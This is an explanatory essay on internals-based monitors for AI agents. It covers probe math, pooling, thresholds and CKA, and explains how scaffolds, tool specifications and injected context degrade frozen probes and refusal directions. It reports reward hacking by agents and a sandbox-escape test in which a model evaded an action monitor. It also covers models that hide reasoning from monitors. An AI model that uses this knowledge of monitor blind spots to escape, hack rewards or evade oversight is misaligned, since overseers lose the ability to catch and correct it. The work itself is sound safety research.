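# How agent scaffolding and injected context change a model's internal representations, and what that does to monitors that read them

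## Probes, thresholds and agent scaffolds

An *internals-based monitor* takes internal values that a large language model computes while handling a request, reduces them to a score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers use such monitors to catch people who want help with a cyberattack, for example, or to catch a model that is cheating on its task.

Engineers usually build these monitors on one kind of input, often plain chat. But many models now run as *agents*, meaning that software around the model gives it tools, lets it act in several steps, and adds text to its input that no user wrote. The software and the text it supplies make up the *scaffold* (or *harness*). The added text, such as a tool result or a stored memory, is *injected context*. Injected context changes the numbers the monitor reads, but there is little research on how much this matters. Most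 measurements come from open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and few studies compare two complete scaffolds.

### From text to a score

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, a list of several thousand numbers called an *activation*. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per vector, so an input of 1,000 tokens produces 80,000 activations. In models of this type, an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the same word has different activations when the text before it differs.

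A *probe* is a small classifier that turns an activation into a score. The linear kind computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. With three entries instead of thousands, w = (1, −2, 0.5), h = (2, 0.5, 2) and b = −1 give 2 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

Training a probe means choosing w and b while leaving the language model unchanged. Researchers run texts with yes-or-no labels through the model, save the activations at one layer, and fit the probe to predict the labels from those activations. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns each score into a probability p, so a score of 1 becomes about 0.73. The fitting procedure then adjusts w and b to make the total loss small. Each positive example adds −log p to the loss and each negative one adds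 −log(1 − p), so confident mistakes add the most.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes at layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which the model's answer could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o wrote and graded the training texts. The researchers removed texts that were ambiguous or that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial". Without the word-based filter, a probe may learn to detect such words instead of high stakes. This is a particular concern for agents because scaffolds have a very distinctive vocabulary.

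We can get a vector like w with less computation by averaging the activations over examples that have some property and subtracting the average over examples that lack it. The result is a *direction*, a fixed vector whose presence in an activation people take as a sign of a concept. For example, the *refusal direction* is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on benign ones. The dot product of a direction with a new activation gives a score, just as the dot product with w does in a probe.

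Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a direction of this sort for reward hacking, which is when an agent earns credit for a task through a shortcut such as copying the answer key. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, computed the direction by subtracting averages over simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction represented, the company's researchers looked up the internet passages that activated it most strongly. One was about computers that manufacturers design to be fast only during the speed test, and another was about an image-translation system that hid information it would need later in a nearly invisible signal. These passages are decent evidence that the direction is related to cheating, but they don't rule out that it also reflects other things, because subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets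 of examples. If the positive examples also happen to be longer or contain more code, some of that difference ends up in the direction too.

### From scores to alarms

A probe applied at every token produces one score per token, and *pooling* combines them into the single score a monitor uses. The mean, the obvious choice, dilutes a few high scores when the input is long. Suppose ten suspicious tokens score 5 each and every other token scores −1. The mean is −0.4 in a 100-token message and −0.98 in a 3,000-token input containing the same ten tokens. The maximum is 5 in both cases, but each extra token adds another chance of a stray high score.

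Several pooling rules fall between the two. One averages scores over short windows and keeps the highest average. Another takes the peak of a running average in which the newest token counts for half. An attention probe learns from the training data which tokens to weight more heavily. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules on conversations unlike their training data and found that attention weighting, a score-weighted average and the plain mean worked best. Using only the last token did consistently badly, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on nearly all of it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that attention weighting raised too many alarms on long inputs, and switched to a rule built on maxima. The best pooling rule therefore depends partly on input length, which scaffolds increase. However, both studies varied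 the kind of prompt, not the scaffold.

The last part of the monitor is the *threshold*, the pooled score above which it raises an alarm. Monitoring an agent also requires deciding whether to count alarms per step, per run or per task. A *frozen* monitor keeps its old probe and threshold when used in a new setting.

To see how a monitor's results are measured, suppose a bank's monitor scores seven transfer requests. The three fraudulent ones get 2.1, 0.9 and −0.2, and the four genuine ones get 1.4, −0.5, −1.0 and −1.8. With the threshold at 0, the monitor flags two of the three fraudulent requests, a *detection rate* of 67%, and one of the four genuine requests, a *false-alarm rate* of 25%. Raising the threshold to 1.5 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then catches only one of the three frauds.

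*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here the fraud scores higher in ten of the 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of a fraud and a genuine request, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, not on a threshold. Adding 3 to all seven scores would leave it at 0.83, but at a threshold of 0 every genuine request would then set off the alarm.

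A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases at a low false-alarm rate. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best monitor built from a full language model detected 55%. A 1% false-alarm rate would give a service with a million harmless requests a day 10,000 false alarms daily. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such probes should not act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They work better as a first filter, where an alarm only sends the case to a slower, more compute-intensive check.

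### Why developers use activations

The first reason is that probes need little extra compute. Kramár and colleagues point out that having a second language model review everything can double the compute required if the two models are about equally capable. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model already computes, so it adds little more than a dot product per token. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a million times less compute than medium-sized language models that performed about as well.

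The second reason is that the usual alternative, having another model review an agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them, is getting worse. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, defines *monitorability* as how well an overseer can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening in the models AISI tests before release. The technical report on the same tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

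*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. It also describes a test in which AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

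Developers report the same trend. Pachocki (2026), at OpenAI, expects written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models scale. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* uses two admittedly imperfect proxies, how well a model reasons without writing and how well it controls what it writes, and names actions and activations as other things to monitor. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the model among the most capable it had tested at controlling its written thinking, and called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

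This evidence counts against relying on text, but it does not establish that activations are a better source. Goodfire has more direct evidence, since its probes caught reward hacking that monitors of written reasoning missed. But three open-weight models in that work hacked rewards in 50 to 96% of their runs on common agent benchmarks. Rare misconduct is harder to monitor, because nearly all runs contain none and even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

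Activation monitors are in commercial use. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic announced in February 2026 that the release of Claude Opus 4.6 came with new probes for cyber misuse, which measure activations while the model generates its response. They said that Anthropic might block malicious traffic in real time, and that this would hinder some legitimate security research. By June the probe had become the first of two stages. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a probe that screens all of Fable 5's traffic for cyber misuse and passes anything suspicious to a trained language-model classifier, which takes the probe's verdict into account when deciding whether to block the conversation. If it does, an older model answers instead on most interfaces. Google has also put misuse probes into its Gemini products.

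Anthropic says it weighted the training data for its cyber classifiers toward long-running agent tasks because such tasks make widespread abuse possible. The choice therefore does not show that probes trained on chat fail on agents, but it does mean the monitor was trained on agent-like text from the start, unlike many research probes.

### One request, two inputs

Suppose a bank customer types, "Please send 2,400 euros to Marta Klein. Her bank details are in her last email." In plain chat, the model's input is little more than this message and a few markers that show where it begins and ends. The model can only reply in words.

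Now put the same model inside an agent scaffold that can make payments. By the time the model has to decide on the transfer, its input looks roughly like this. (JSON, which appears in several rows, is a text format for structured data, full of braces and quotation marks.)

| Part of the input | Example text |
|---|---|
| Role description | You are the bank's payments assistant. Act only for the account holder. |
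| Tool specifications | `{"name": "make_transfer", "description": "Send money from the customer's account", "parameters": {"iban": "string", "amount": "number"}}`, and a similar entry for `search_email` |
| Action format | Think briefly, then output one JSON object with the keys "tool" and "arguments". |
| Retrieved memory | 12 March: the customer said that Marta Klein is the landlord. |
| Customer's request | Please send 2,400 euros to Marta Klein. Her bank details are in her last email. |
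| Tool result | `{"from": "Marta Klein", "text": "My bank has changed. Please pay into this new account today."}` |

The last row comes from the *action loop*. The model writes a call to `search_email`, and the scaffold parses the call, runs the search, appends both the call and its result to the input, and runs the model again. A real scaffold may list dozens of tools and repeat the loop many times, so the customer's two sentences can be a tiny share of the text.

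The model's weights and the customer's words are the same in both cases, but the activations on those words differ because a role description, a block of JSON and a memory now come before them. Pooling now covers many more tokens, most of them boilerplate. A probe that uses only the last token would now score the end of a tool result instead of the end of the customer's message.

Part of that change is useful. An urgent note about a new bank account is a common sign of payment fraud, so a fraud monitor should score the second input higher. But the role description and tool specifications are identical for every customer, honest or not, so any shift they cause is not evidence of fraud. The score alone does not separate the two effects.

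Then the bank replaces its agent software. The new scaffold has differently written tool specifications, requires a different action format and puts memories in a different place, while the model, the customers and the frauds stay the same. The bank fitted the probe and set the threshold under the old scaffold. Does a monitor trained under one scaffold still work under another?

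## How added text moves a probe's score

Whether the bank's monitor still works depends on how the new text changes the activations it scores. Some changes can be fixed with a new threshold, but others make the old probe useless at any threshold. Both kinds start with attention, which carries information from the start of an input to later tokens.

### How earlier text reaches later activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer, information moves between tokens through *attention*. At each layer, the model computes three vectors from every token's activation: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to and including that one, and turns the results into weights:

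weight of token s = exp(q·k_s / √d) / Σ_u exp(q·k_u / √d)

Here q is the query of the token that the model is updating, k_s is the key of token s, d is the length of these vectors, and the sum runs over all the tokens that the model compares. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. The model then takes the weighted average of the value vectors, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the token's activation. A feed-forward network transforms each activation separately, and the next layer repeats these steps. Each layer has many *attention heads*, which compute these averages in parallel with different queries, keys and values.

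Suppose the last word of the bank customer's request attends to two earlier words, and the exponentials for them are 3 and 1. Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If their values contribute +1 and −1 to the fraud score, attention adds 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Now put a tool specification in front of the request, with an exponential of 4 and a contribution of 2. The weights become 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, and attention adds 1.25. The customer's words haven't changed, but the tool specification adds 1 to the score and halves the weight on those words, so they add only 0.25.

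The next layer then computes its queries, keys and values from the altered activations, so a word's activations can change even if it gives the tool specification no attention weight, because it attends to other words whose activations changed.

It would be a mistake to estimate the effect by counting tokens. A scaffold with 5,000 tokens of boilerplate doesn't automatically take nearly all the weight from a 30-token request, because the weights depend on how well queries and keys match. Models also tend to give a lot of weight to the first token regardless of what it is, a pattern known as an *attention sink*. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) links these sinks to a handful of tokens whose activations can be several orders of magnitude larger than usual. (Those tokens cause trouble for averages too, as we will see.)

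Text after the request can't change the activations on the request's tokens. The bank's tool result, for example, affects only its own tokens and later ones. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fixed first token has the same activations whatever text follows it. Likewise, if the bank starts every input with the same role description and tool specifications, the activations on that opening block are the same for every customer.

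In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) traced the influence of a system prompt to particular attention heads. They ran Llama-3.1-8B with a prompt that asked for honest answers and with prompts that told it to lie, then copied average head activations from the lying runs into the honest ones. Most heads made little difference on their own, but copying a few in the middle layers reproduced most of the change in the model's answers. Copying the same number of random heads had almost no effect. However, the model has to act on an instruction to lie, and a long list of unused tools may affect it through a different mechanism.

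### Every score moves by the same amount

Suppose a frozen monitor's scores on harmless and harmful requests follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. The monitor's threshold is 1.645. A scaffold then changes the activations.

| Change | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 5% | 64% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.92 | 12.6% | 80% |
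| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.6% | 44% |
| Harmful scores fall by 1 | 0.76 | 5% | 26% |
| Class difference turns by 35° | 0.88 | 5% | 50% |

In the simplest case, a scaffold adds the same vector c to every activation. The new score is w·(h + c) + b, which is the old score plus w·c. This leaves AUROC unchanged, but if w·c is 0.5, the false-alarm rate more than doubles. Raising the threshold by 0.5 restores the probe's original classifications.

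Only the part of c that lies along w changes the score. If c pointed in a random direction in a space with 4,096 dimensions, typically only about 1/64 of its length would lie along w, so a scaffold could move the activations a long way with little effect on the score. But there is no reason to expect c's direction to be random. For example, if the probe partly learned to detect urgent wording, a role description full of warnings will push the activations along w.

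Real shifts can be larger than 0.5. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied model updates rather than scaffolds, keeping the prompts the same and replacing the model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any comparison. If the scores follow a bell curve of constant width, that rise requires a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations. The width can change too, and Shire and Kim needed both the mean and the spread of the scores to explain their results. In our example, if harmless scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1, they would set off false alarms 10% of the time, even with their mean still at 0.

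### The signal weakens or turns

A scaffold may change the scores of harmful requests differently from those of harmless ones. Suppose harmful scores drop by 1 and harmless scores don't change. Detection falls from 64% to 26%, but the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, so anyone who watches only harmless traffic will think the monitor is fine. Lowering the threshold to 0.645 would bring detection back to 64%, but 26% of harmless requests would then also set off the alarm.

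Giving a model tools may have a similar effect. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that tool-enabled prompts lowered the refusal signal on harmful requests in four of five models. Such a drop could mean that the signal weakened or that every score shifted, and comparing it with the change in scores on harmless requests would help show which.

Alternatively, the model may still separate the two classes just as well, but along a different direction. The class difference is the vector from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and the probe measures only the part of it that lies along w. If this vector turns by an angle θ, the gap between the average scores shrinks from 2 to 2 cos θ. At 35 degrees the gap is 1.64, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. (This assumes that harmless requests still average 0 and that activations vary equally in all directions.) A new probe trained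 under the new scaffold would get back to 0.92. We can't tell from the frozen probe's scores whether the signal has turned or weakened, since either can shrink the gap to 1.64, but we can find out by training a new probe.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how strongly a direction can depend on the wording of the prompts used to compute it. Noël studied directions for evaluation awareness, which is whether a model registers that it is being tested. The usual method takes the average activations on prompts that announce a test and subtracts the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, put identical task text into all 36 combinations, and computed a direction for each combination in ten open-weight models with at most 7 billion parameters. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks were practically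 the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different wordings had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

In our example, a turn of 68 degrees would reduce AUROC to 0.70 and detection to 19%, but I don't expect a scaffold's wording alone to turn the direction that far. In Noël's design, wording is what distinguishes the two classes, so it directly affects the direction. A scaffold's boilerplate precedes both harmless and harmful requests, so most of what it adds cancels when we subtract one class's average from the other's. The remainder is the interaction, the extent to which the boilerplate changes how the model processes harmful requests in particular.

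Yang and colleagues measured such an interaction, because they added the same instruction to both classes. They took the difference between average activations on true and false statements under the honest prompt, and again under a prompt to lie. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were roughly parallel in the early layers where true and false first separate. They diverged from about layer 9 and were nearly opposite in later layers. True and false statements were still easy to tell apart under both prompts, so a newly trained probe would do well, but a frozen probe in a late layer would rank them backwards. With the numbers from our example, a full reversal gives an AUROC of 0.08, far worse than guessing.

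The pattern held for a wide range of the 156 lying instructions that Yang and colleagues tried. It isn't specific to lying, because it also appeared when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view. But both tasks require the model to turn one answer into another, and Yang and colleagues kept only the runs in which it succeeded. Most scaffold text doesn't require anything like that. The result does suggest that the choice of layer matters, because a probe placed before the directions diverge would have kept working under an instruction that reverses a later probe's scores.

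### Longer inputs

Added text would dilute a score averaged over all tokens even if every activation on the request stayed the same. Suppose 20 tokens in the request each score 20 points higher when the request is harmful than when it is harmless. Those tokens make up 10% of a 200-token input, so they raise its average by 2 points, but they make up only 0.1% of a 20,000-token input, where they raise the average by 0.02.

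How far AUROC falls depends on the noise. If the averages keep a standard deviation of 1, AUROC falls to 0.51. If the noise is independent from token to token, averaging over 100 times as many tokens also cuts the standard deviation to 0.1, and AUROC is 0.56. Almost no score of either class then comes near the frozen threshold of 1.645, so the monitor stops raising alarms.

Boilerplate that never changes has a more predictable effect. If it makes up 90% of the tokens and always has the same activations, the pooled average is nine-tenths of a constant plus one-tenth of the average over the remaining tokens. This shifts all the scores and brings them closer together. If the boilerplate and request lengths were fixed, one could calculate a new threshold from this formula, but the boilerplate's share of the tokens changes whenever the agent takes another step.

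The unusually large activations on early tokens also make averages misleading. If the first token alone has a score of 400, it adds 2 to a 200-token average but only 0.02 to a 20,000-token one, so the extra length alone lowers the average by almost 2. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, during early debugging, averaging activations over all tokens made almost any two words look identical, even random pairs, because a single early token dominated the average. The researchers dropped that token from then on. Noël also left out the marker that opens the input.

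A monitor that uses the maximum token score has the opposite problem: added text can cause false alarms. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a stray score above the threshold, a harmless input sets off the alarm 2% of the time at 200 tokens and 86% of the time at 20,000. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so real rates should grow more slowly. A fixed opening block doesn't add to this random risk, because its tokens score the same for every customer. If one scores above the threshold, the bank will notice on the first day. The risk grows with text that varies, such as tool results and retrieved memories.

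A probe that reads a single token is not a safer choice than one that pools over many. *Latent Undertow* (2026) added typing errors to prompts and measured how the scores of several probes changed in Llama-3.1-8B. For the most affected 5% of malicious prompts, the score of a linear probe that used one token position fell by at least 0.49. The corresponding drop for a linear probe averaged over tokens was 0.022, and the scores of probes with attention weighting or a rule built on maxima barely changed. Pooling therefore helps against small disturbances scattered through a text. The experiment has little bearing on dilution, however, because typos don't add thousands of tokens.

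### Comparing whole sets of activations

Researchers who want to know how much a prompt changes a model's activations often use a general measure of similarity instead of a particular probe. The most common one is *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). Take n items, such as the tokens of a query, and record the activation on each under two conditions. The activations from one condition form the rows of a matrix X and those from the other form the rows of Y. After subtracting each column's average, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compute linear CKA as

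CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is an easier way to think about the formula. Make a table of the dot products between every pair of rows in X, make another for Y, and treat the two tables as long vectors. CKA is the cosine of the angle between them. It is close to 1 if items that resemble each other in one condition also resemble each other in the other, and it can go down to 0.

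By design, CKA stays the same if we rotate all the activations together or multiply them all by the same number. It also subtracts the column averages, which removes any vector that the second condition adds to every row. These properties suit comparisons between separately trained networks, which need not use the same coordinates, but they are a problem for a frozen probe because the probe depends on the coordinates.

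Suppose activations have only two entries, with two honest requests at (0, 0) and (0, 1) and two fraudulent ones at (2, 0) and (2, 1). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 gives the honest requests a score of 0 and the fraudulent ones a score of 2, so a threshold of 1 separates them. If a scaffold adds (3, 0) to all four activations, the scores become 3, 3, 5 and 5, and the probe flags every request. If the scaffold instead rotates the activations by 90 degrees, both the honest and the fraudulent pairs score 0 and −1, so the probe can't tell them apart. In both cases, the CKA between the original and changed activations is exactly 1.

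### Twenty system prompts in 17 models

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, used CKA to measure how much a system prompt changes a model's activations. They ran 100 general queries through 17 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, once without a system prompt and once with each of 20 prompts. For each query and layer, they compared the activations with and without the prompt, and averaged CKA over the queries. They counted a layer as changed if the average was below 0.95.

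The prompts fell into five categories, with four prompts in each. The table shows the average share of layers that changed in the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Category | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | You are a grumpy old man who hates technology. | 50.3% |
| Format | Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs. | 44.5% |
| Domain | You are a physics professor at MIT. | 26.2% |
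| Safety | Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution. | 7.3% |
| Minimal | You are a helpful assistant. | 4.9% |

Prompt length doesn't explain the order, since the safety prompts average 15.0 tokens and the persona prompts 13.8. Among the personas, a Shakespearean actor who answers in iambic pentameter changed 61.2% of layers and a kindergarten teacher 36.2%, so more unusual styles seem to have a larger effect. The share of layers changed also varied by model. Averaged over all the prompts, it was 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. Model size alone doesn't account for this variation, since the share was 64.2% in Llama-3.1-70B but 20.1% in the slightly larger Qwen-2.5-72B. Both large models showed the gap between persona and safety prompts.

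Usama and Chang also trained a classifier at each layer to predict the prompt's category from the difference between the activations with and without the prompt. The classifiers were right 98% of the time on average, compared with 21% for guessing. They conclude that models encode a safety instruction at every layer but don't reorganise their computation in response. They think this helps explain why jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, keep working.

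To test whether the changed layers affect behaviour, the researchers replaced activations in the five layers with the lowest CKA, using activations from a run without the prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the output more than doing the same to the five layers with the highest CKA. They measured the share of lines that looked like code in answers to ten programming questions. This is a reasonable test for persona and format prompts, but it provides little evidence about safety prompts.

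### Why a high CKA does not clear a frozen probe

The data don't support the idea that a frozen probe will keep working when a developer adds safety instructions, even though the 7.3% figure could be read to mean that such instructions hardly change the activations. I also doubt part of what Usama and Chang conclude about the models themselves.

The two main results, high CKA and 98% decoding, fit together without any gap between encoding an instruction and acting on it. Suppose that a safety prompt adds roughly the same vector to every token of a query. CKA removes that vector before it compares anything, and the classifier gets its input from exactly the difference in which the vector appears. A frozen probe would see it too, as a shift of w·c in every score. Usama and Chang don't show that this is what happens, but their measurements can't rule it out. (The 98% may also be a little flattering.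 There are only 19 prompts to recognise, so unless the test prompts were absent from training, the classifier could learn individual prompts instead of categories.)

CKA is also less sensitive to small changes than a probe's score is. Usama and Chang prove that the first-order effect of a small change cancels out of CKA, so CKA drops in proportion to the square of the change. A probe's score shifts in direct proportion to the change. Halving the change therefore cuts the drop in CKA to about a quarter but only halves the shift in the score. A change that barely lowers CKA can still move a score across a threshold.

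The comparison between restrictive and permissive instructions has the same weakness. The safety category includes one prompt that tells the model it has no restrictions. Its CKA values across layers correlate at 0.997 with those of the three restrictive prompts, and Usama and Chang take this to mean that both kinds of instruction use the same computational pathways. But two prompts that push activations equally far in opposite directions can have identical CKA values at every layer. In our example, an upward push of 0.5 gives a false-alarm rate of 12.6%, while a downward push of the same size gives 1.6%.

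The queries covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, so a rule about refusing dangerous requests had little bearing on them. Testing whether a safety prompt weakens the signal on harmful requests, or changes its direction, requires using harmful requests.

With short texts, CKA can also be high for unrelated data, because each token has far more activation values than there are tokens. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation for random matrices, which simplifies to P / (P + N + 1) when both have N rows and P columns. For a 20-token query and activations with 4,096 entries, this is 4,096 / 4,117, or 0.995, so two sets of pure noise would look like an unchanged layer.

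Unlike this noise, real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers the chance level, and many layers in the study did fall below 0.95. But we don't know what the chance level was, meaning how high CKA stays when the two sets have nothing in common. Usama and Chang report that CKA averages 0.997 ± 0.003 when the prompts are identical, which puts their cut-off about 16 standard deviations below that average, but this doesn't measure the chance level. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, recommend shuffling the rows of one matrix many times and recomputing the similarity, which would estimate it. Murphy and colleagues recommend a corrected version of CKA that averages zero for unrelated data.

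There is also direct evidence that a probe can fail with little change in CKA. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt deleted directions from the last-layer activations of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, starting with those along which the activations varied least. They had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA showed a larger difference than it does between two training runs with different random starting points. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. A monitor that relies on a direction with little variation could likewise lose most of its signal without a large change in CKA.

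CKA can also drop sharply when a linear probe would still work. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that this can happen when one class of activations moves further from the other, even if the same linear classifier still separates them with the same margin. Moving a single item far enough also makes CKA drop. So the 50.3% for persona prompts is not the share of layers at which a frozen probe would break.

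Usama and Chang report that models in which more layers changed, as measured by CKA, also gave more varied answers across the 20 prompts (rank correlation 0.76). This correlation is across models, so it is weak evidence of which prompts matter within one model. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) changed a model's stored keys and values in several ways and found that similar representation alignment scores went with different behaviour.

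I think the half of the study about personas and formats is more useful for agent monitoring. Nearly every scaffold has a role description and a required output format, and one of the 20 prompts asks for JSON with fixed keys, much as the bank's scaffold does. Neither a constant shift nor a common rotation lowers CKA, so they can't fully explain a drop. When CKA drops, the prompt has changed how the tokens relate to one another, or at least moved a few extreme ones. Subtracting an average offset from the activations would then not fully restore them.

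Still, these are prompts of about 15 tokens, with no tools, memory or action loop, and Usama and Chang did not apply a probe for harm to any of the activations. A scaffold's effect on such a probe could be measured simply by running the same labelled requests with and without the scaffold, comparing the average score of each class, and computing the angle between the class differences in the two conditions. The results would show how far the scores had shifted, whether the gap between the classes had shrunk, and whether a new probe could restore it.

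## Tool specifications and the refusal signal

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same labelled requests in plain chat and in an agent's input, and scored both versions with one fixed refusal direction. Of all the parts of the agent's input, the list of tools made harmful and benign requests hardest to tell apart by score, mostly because of its JSON format.

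*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing the refusal direction from a chat model's activations largely disables refusal, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless instructions. A score along this direction is therefore an obvious candidate for a monitor.

### Adding the scaffold one part at a time

Pan and colleagues started with 400 harmful requests from ToolSafety, a dataset of tool-use tasks with detailed tool specifications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each request into a benign one with as few changes as possible, and the researchers checked the rewrites by hand. Both requests in a pair share a scenario and a set of tools, so differences in topic can do little to separate harmful requests from benign ones. The researchers computed the refusal direction from 280 pairs in plain chat and tested it on the other 120, always using the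 activation at the last token of the input.

The chat input held only the model's default system prompt and the request. Later inputs added a role description, then instructions for calling tools, and finally the tool specifications. The direction from chat stayed fixed throughout, as it would in a frozen monitor. The table shows the AUROC for telling harmful requests from benign ones.

| Model | Plain chat | + role description | + tool-use instructions | + tool specifications | Plain chat with harmless padding |
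|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.933 | 0.891 | 0.740 | 0.916 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.901 | 0.894 | 0.863 | 0.786 | 0.867 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.904 |

The role description had almost no effect on the refusal signal, even though persona prompts changed half of all layers in the CKA measurements described earlier. The tool-use instructions reduced the signal by 0.03 to 0.04. Adding the tool specifications lowered it by a further 0.15 in Llama, 0.08 in Qwen and 0.07 in Mistral.

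Pan and colleagues attribute an average drop of 0.136 to the specifications, but they measure it from plain chat, so it includes the effect of the role and the tool-calling instructions. The specifications account for about 0.10 of the drop and are still the largest single contributor in every model. However, the researchers added the parts in only one order, so we don't know what effect the specifications would have without the tool-calling instructions before them.

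The padded chat input, which is about as long as the full agent input, tests whether length alone could explain the drop. Padding accounts for only about 6% of the total drop in Llama, but about 30% in Qwen. Because the score uses a single token, the effect of padding can't be the dilution that occurs when scores are averaged over many tokens.

The paper gives no confidence intervals. With 120 requests in each class, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.74 is about 0.03. Comparisons between AUROCs measured on the same requests are more precise, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 still mean little.

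### What a new direction recovers

To test whether the refusal signal had weakened or changed direction, Pan and colleagues computed a new direction in Llama from agent inputs. The new direction reached an AUROC of 0.834 on those inputs, while the old one reached 0.740 on the same inputs and 0.927 in plain chat. So roughly half of the loss came from the old direction no longer matching the signal, and the other half remained even with the new direction.

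AUROC is not a linear scale, though. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, the three values correspond to gaps between the class means of 2.06 standard deviations in chat, 0.91 for the agent with the old direction and 1.37 with the new one. By this measure, the new direction recovers 40% of the lost gap. At a threshold that gives 5% false alarms, detection would be 66% in chat, 23% for the agent with the old direction and 39% with the new one. These detection rates assume that the deployer has reset the threshold for the agent.

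The remaining loss may also overstate how much information is gone. Subtracting two averages is a simple way to get a direction, and a trained probe might separate the classes better.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and benign agent tasks. They also subtracted the average activation on benign requests from the average on harmful ones, but called the result a "harm direction" and reserved "refusal direction" for the difference between refused and accepted requests.

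In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm direction computed from chat had an AUROC of 0.947 in chat and 0.809 with tools, and a recomputed direction reached 0.892 with tools. This is close to the pattern Pan and colleagues found with different requests. In Qwen3-8B, however, the recomputed direction did slightly worse than the chat direction (0.868 against 0.896). The even split between misalignment and lost signal is therefore a result about one model, and recomputing the direction doesn't always help.

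### Format and meaning

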